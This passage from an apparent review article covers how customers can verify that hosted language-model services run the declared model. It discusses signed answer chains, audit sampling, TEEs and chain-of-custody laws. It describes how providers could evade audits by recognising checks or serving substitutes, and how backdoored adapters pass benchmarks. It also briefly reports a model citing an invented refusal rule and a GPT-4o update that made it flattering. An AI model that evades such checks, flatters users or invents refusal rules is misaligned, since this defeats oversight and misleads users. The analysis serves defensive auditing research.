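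Answers that arrive in pieces need more care, since an attacker could drop or reorder pieces without changing any of them. Let $r$ be the hash of the customer's request and $e$ the hash of the request after any rewriting that the customer has agreed to accept, with $e = r$ if there was none. If $C_i$ is the $i$-th piece of the answer and $H$ is a hash function, the provider computes

$$h_0 = H(r, e), \qquad h_i = H\big(h_{i-1},\, H(i, C_i)\big),$$

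and signs the last value, $h_n$. (The full version also adds labels so that nobody can pass off one kind of hash as another.) Each value depends on the one before it, so adding, removing, altering or reordering any piece changes $h_n$, and the signature no longer matches. The provider can sign intermediate values as well, so a customer whose connection drops can still verify the part that arrived.

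Trusted intermediaries may change a request or answer if they sign a receipt for the change. If an intermediary changes how the answer is divided into pieces, the customer can verify only the complete result. The receipts show who made each change, but not that the change was sensible.

Guan states that the signature doesn't prove which weights ran, rule out hidden prompts or show that the answer is true. Its reliability also depends on who signs. One seller in the Dragos study added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. If the provider behind that seller signed the request it received, the check would fail because the hash of that request would differ from the hash of the customer's original. If the customer had accepted the seller as the signer, the record could look correct.

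Guan presents AEX as a complement to attestation. If a TEE creates the signing key and attests to it along with the weights and configuration, each signature ties one answer to one declared program. A router couldn't alter that answer unnoticed, and a provider couldn't produce the signature outside the TEE without breaking or misusing it. An intruder inside the engine, as at NEAR AI, could still alter the answer before the program signed it. AEX is a prototype that Guan has tested on simulated providers and routers.

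## Where the four approaches disagree, and what the evidence shows

### Who has to cooperate

Outside tests need the least help from the provider, who may be the suspect. The approaches also differ in what they cover, the resources they require and how they fail.

| Approach | Access needed | Parts of the integrity claim covered | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | An ordinary account and a reference model | All four together, but only on average over many answers | Usually under $1 per audit | The provider recognises the tests, or alters too few answers to notice |
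| Replay | The weights, settings and random seed | Model, configuration and sampling; delivery if the customer supplies the answer received | One extra pass through the model per checked answer | The verifier colludes with the provider, and customers of a closed model can't replace it |
| Mathematical proof | A provider that generates proofs | All four, if the proof includes sampling and the customer checks it against the answer received | At least 40 times the work of inference for a full proof | Too slow to cover every answer |
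| Attested hardware | A provider that uses TEEs and publishes its code | Model and configuration if the measurement includes them; sampling; delivery if the program signs its answers | 3–16% in one test | A flaw in the attested program, or an attack on the chip |

Zhou and colleagues examined 20 published defences against a dishonest or prying provider and found that customers can use only six of them on their own. Five of the six disguise or hold back parts of the prompt, which protects privacy but not integrity. The sixth is a statistical test that customers can run from outside the provider's systems. The finding seems right for closed models, but it slightly understates what customers can do with open-weight models, because Karvonen and colleagues replayed temperature-zero answers from five public services without any help.

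Cai and colleagues examined TEEs as an alternative to testing the text a model outputs. A provider's refusal to install a TEE would look suspicious only if most honest competitors offered attestation, and few do now.

A blind trial on live services could settle much of this dispute. Some providers would agree to swap models, quantize them or edit prompts at secret times, and researchers would try to detect the changes with each approach. Evidence from real services is thin, especially for defences. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 45 of 70 attack and measurement studies included a production service, but only 15 of 50 defences did.

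Even an outside test needs the provider to supply a list of permitted changes. *CertClaim* (2026), a study of coding-agent services, found that existing audits either accuse honest providers who make permitted changes or miss models derived from the declared one. Loosening the tolerance didn't fix both problems. The study proposes that providers include the permitted configurations in their claim, so that auditors can test whether a single configuration explains all the evidence. A provider then couldn't use different configurations to explain away different anomalies. But an honest service may spread its traffic over several permitted configurations, and it would presumably have to declare that too.

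### How many answers to check

Suppose a provider alters a fraction $f$ of its answers and an auditor checks $n$ answers chosen at random. If every check is decisive, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a provider alters a fraction $f$ of its answers, it takes about $3/f$ checks to have a 95% chance of catching it, or 3,000 checks if 0.1% of answers are altered. Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests in August 2025, and about 375 checks would have given the same chance of detecting this, provided each check could distinguish the wrong servers from the right ones.

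This number doesn't depend on the size of the service, so an expensive method can be affordable if it is used only on a sample. At the price Solberg reports for Sable, 3,000 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $190 and take one graphics processor a little over three days. Outside tests don't benefit in the same way, because the number of answers they need grows roughly with $1/f^2$.

An audit may also catch a provider only after many altered answers have reached customers. If a service gives a million answers a day and an auditor checks 3,000, each answer has a 0.3% chance of inspection. On average, about 330 altered answers reach customers before the auditor finds one, whatever fraction $f$ of its answers the service alters. Auditing at this rate may deter a company that cuts costs, since it has to alter a great many answers to save much, but it would hardly deter an attacker who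 needs to alter only one command.

The formula fails if the provider can recognise the checks. Some methods ask for evidence only after the answer has gone out, so the provider can serve customers from a cheap model and use the advertised one whenever a verifier asks. The method in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) requires the provider to commit to features of its activations when it sends the answer, before the verifier chooses which positions to inspect. In tests on three models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method detected all 17 substitutes, including some trained to imitate the real model's activations. It added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the server processed 32 requests together.

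A provider could still run the declared model alongside a substitute, commit to the declared model's activations, and send the customer the substitute's answer. Liu found that this takes about 97% as long as honest service, so it saves almost no time, but a saboteur could still use it to evade detection.

*Trust from afar* studied the same problem with GPT-2, a small, old model. One cheating responder switched models to pass tests made of repeated tokens, but a single test that mixed different kinds of question exposed the cheating. The paper still concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out switching during an audit, and proposes a zero-knowledge proof that ties each response to a committed model.

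Random checks also give little protection when the attacker targets one person. Suppose the same service alters all 100 answers that one customer receives in a day. Those answers are 0.01% of its traffic, so 3,000 random checks would have only a 26% chance of catching any of them. If the customer could have their own answers checked, a single check would be enough. Auditors therefore need to sample within accounts as well as across the whole service.

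An auditor needs more proofs when a check can miss altered answers. If the check detects an altered answer with probability $d$, the auditor has to replace $f$ with $fd$ in the formula. FlashProve-Next's default sample of 105 tokens detects one changed token in a 500-token answer about 19% of the time. Catching a provider who changes one token in 0.1% of such answers would take almost 16,000 proofs instead of 3,000, even if the provider couldn't retry failed proofs.

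As with Bruckner's fingerprints, false alarms can also outnumber real ones. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 3,000 checks produce about 30 false alarms and three real ones. An auditor could re-examine the 33 flagged answers with a slower, more reliable method. This is probably the best use for mathematical proofs at their current speed.

Most of the experiments described so far fix the alteration in advance. To measure how well sampling works in practice, researchers would have to let an opposing team choose when to tamper and with whose answers, then count how many alterations it made before one was detected.

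### Is a correct run a safe run?

A server can correctly run a poisoned template, a backdoored adapter, or weights that turn harmful when quantized. If the provider declared these components, the output can pass verification under all four approaches. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in a footnote. Their replay scheme detects a tampered server that leaks the weights, but it gives no protection if leaking them is the model's intended behaviour.

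The hash of a published model doesn't show whether someone tampered with its training. Outsiders can check some ordinary software with a reproducible build, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no independent party can do this for a trained model. If someone tampers with the training, outsiders have no correct hash to compare with the published one, and the saved weights still carry a valid chain of attestations.

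Some researchers argue that verification must go together with safety tests of the exact configuration in use, including its prompt, filters, number format and adapters. The LessWrong post *the name is not the model*, for example, compared two routes to a model sold under one name. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged system prompt, which never happened on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and a customer can't tell which.

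The reply is that nobody can evaluate a configuration usefully without first knowing which one it is. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, make this precise. Let $r(i;c)$ be the configuration that a user reaches through the name $i$ in a context $c$, such as a particular time, region or account. The name is stable over a set of contexts if $r(i;c)$ is the same configuration in all of them. A safety claim then makes two assertions:

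1. Somebody tested a configuration and it behaved safely.
2. People who use the name $i$ reach that configuration.

If the second assertion fails, the first may still be true, but nobody can use it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering, then reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis call a stable identity necessary but not sufficient, and they don't claim that it makes a system safe.

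*Hair-Trigger Alignment* supports both sides. It argues, with a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible responses can't guarantee good behaviour after an update. Evaluators therefore have to repeat their tests after each update, and they also need a way to know that one has happened.

These positions are compatible, and which check matters more depends on where the risk comes from. A customer who buys a well-tested model from an unfamiliar host mainly needs to know that the host runs that model. At Prime Intellect, the genuine model's safety training did not protect customers who were talking to the substitute. By contrast, a company that downloads an adapter from a stranger can easily confirm that it is running the file, but doesn't know what the file does.

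*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work on "attestable audits", which combine the two checks. The auditor runs the safety benchmark inside a TEE, and the hardware attests to the model, the test conditions and the results. If the live service later attests to the same model and configuration, a customer has good evidence that the tested configuration produced the answer. As with NEAR AI, a flaw in the attested software could still undermine that evidence.

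An attested benchmark is also limited by its questions. In the GPT-2 experiments, a backdoored model passed every ordinary set of questions, but a single query designed with knowledge of the trigger exposed it. Auditors rarely have that knowledge. In the experiment that is still missing, evaluators would receive many complete configurations, some with hidden backdoors, and report which ones they would approve. Their error rate would show how much a clean evaluation adds to proof of identity.

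### Linking a published evaluation to the served model

Developers publish safety evaluations, and customers send requests to a service with the same name. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, asked whether public documents connect the two. The review covered 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. Its chain-of-custody criterion has three parts:

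- The evaluation identifies the exact version tested.
- The service shows customers an identifier for the version it is running.
- The provider explains which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit the earlier safety claims.

None of the 13 met the full criterion. The review also ran four small tests of live services and found that behaviour varied with the type of response, the host, the language and the date, in one case over 30 days of repeated, deterministic queries. It couldn't determine what caused these differences because the services weren't tied to an evaluated version.

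A second review, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), scored nine developers and seven hosts, and found that no developer gave outsiders a way to confirm which evaluation applied to a given answer. Lack of testing isn't the main problem, since seven of the developers published numerical safety results. But only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers can also request, and some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest results across several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 used general names such as "gpt-5-main", while the service offered dated versions, and the report didn't match one to the other.

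The same name can also refer to different models over time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Dated names are more stable, but Ristea and Mavroudis found that the configuration reported under them still varies. Over two months they sent 69,600 identical requests to OpenAI under six model names and recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the server's configuration. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code never accounted for more than 19% of responses. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so a new code doesn't necessarily mean that the weights changed, but this much variation means an auditor can't use the code as a stable identifier. OpenAI has since marked it as deprecated.

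Abraham and Bucknall point to the host Replicate as proof that a better system is practical. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. They go too far in saying that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served files are identical to those tested, because Replicate itself reports the hash. The hash is a precise claim about what is being served, but it still has to be checked with one of the four approaches.

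One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. A low score means only that public evidence is missing, not that a company served an untested model.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also meet further requirements, including adversarial testing. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those with models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

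The code does not quite require developers to link the model they evaluated to the model they serve. On the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, developers give the model's name, its public versions and, "where available", evidence of authenticity, such as a hash for downloadable files or the web address of a service. Regulators can request this evidence, but the form doesn't require developers to give it to companies that build on the model. A web address also doesn't show which model answers a request, only where the request goes.

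The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk. It calls for a full risk assessment before release and again later under certain conditions. It covers models rather than whole systems, but assessments should consider the surrounding software and the computing power available at inference. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluations must also match the model's expected use. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* reads the code as requiring developers to report the system prompts of their own products. A regulator could therefore learn which configuration a company tested and meant to run, but the company doesn't have to prove that its servers are running it.

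California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe it, requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". Like the EU rules, it leaves room for argument about which changes count. For example, quantizing a model or adding a few lines to its system prompt might not count as substantial.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the AI Act, China's rules on generative AI and the main American risk framework. None requires that customers be able to verify which model processed their request. Their list doesn't include the California law, which requires companies to disclose changes, but disclosure wouldn't let customers verify the model either. Lying about a model may still break a contract or consumer law, but the customer would need evidence of the lie.

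Contracts can make that evidence harder to collect. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing use. A customer who runs outside tests may therefore be breaking the terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith tests for research, auditing or governance.

They would also replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and any change to a prompt, filter, tokenizer or routing rule would require a logged disclosure. The third is the easiest to apply because nobody has to agree on a threshold. It would have covered both the edit to Grok's prompt and the instruction that made Claude Code's replies shorter, but it would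 still depend on providers reporting their own changes.
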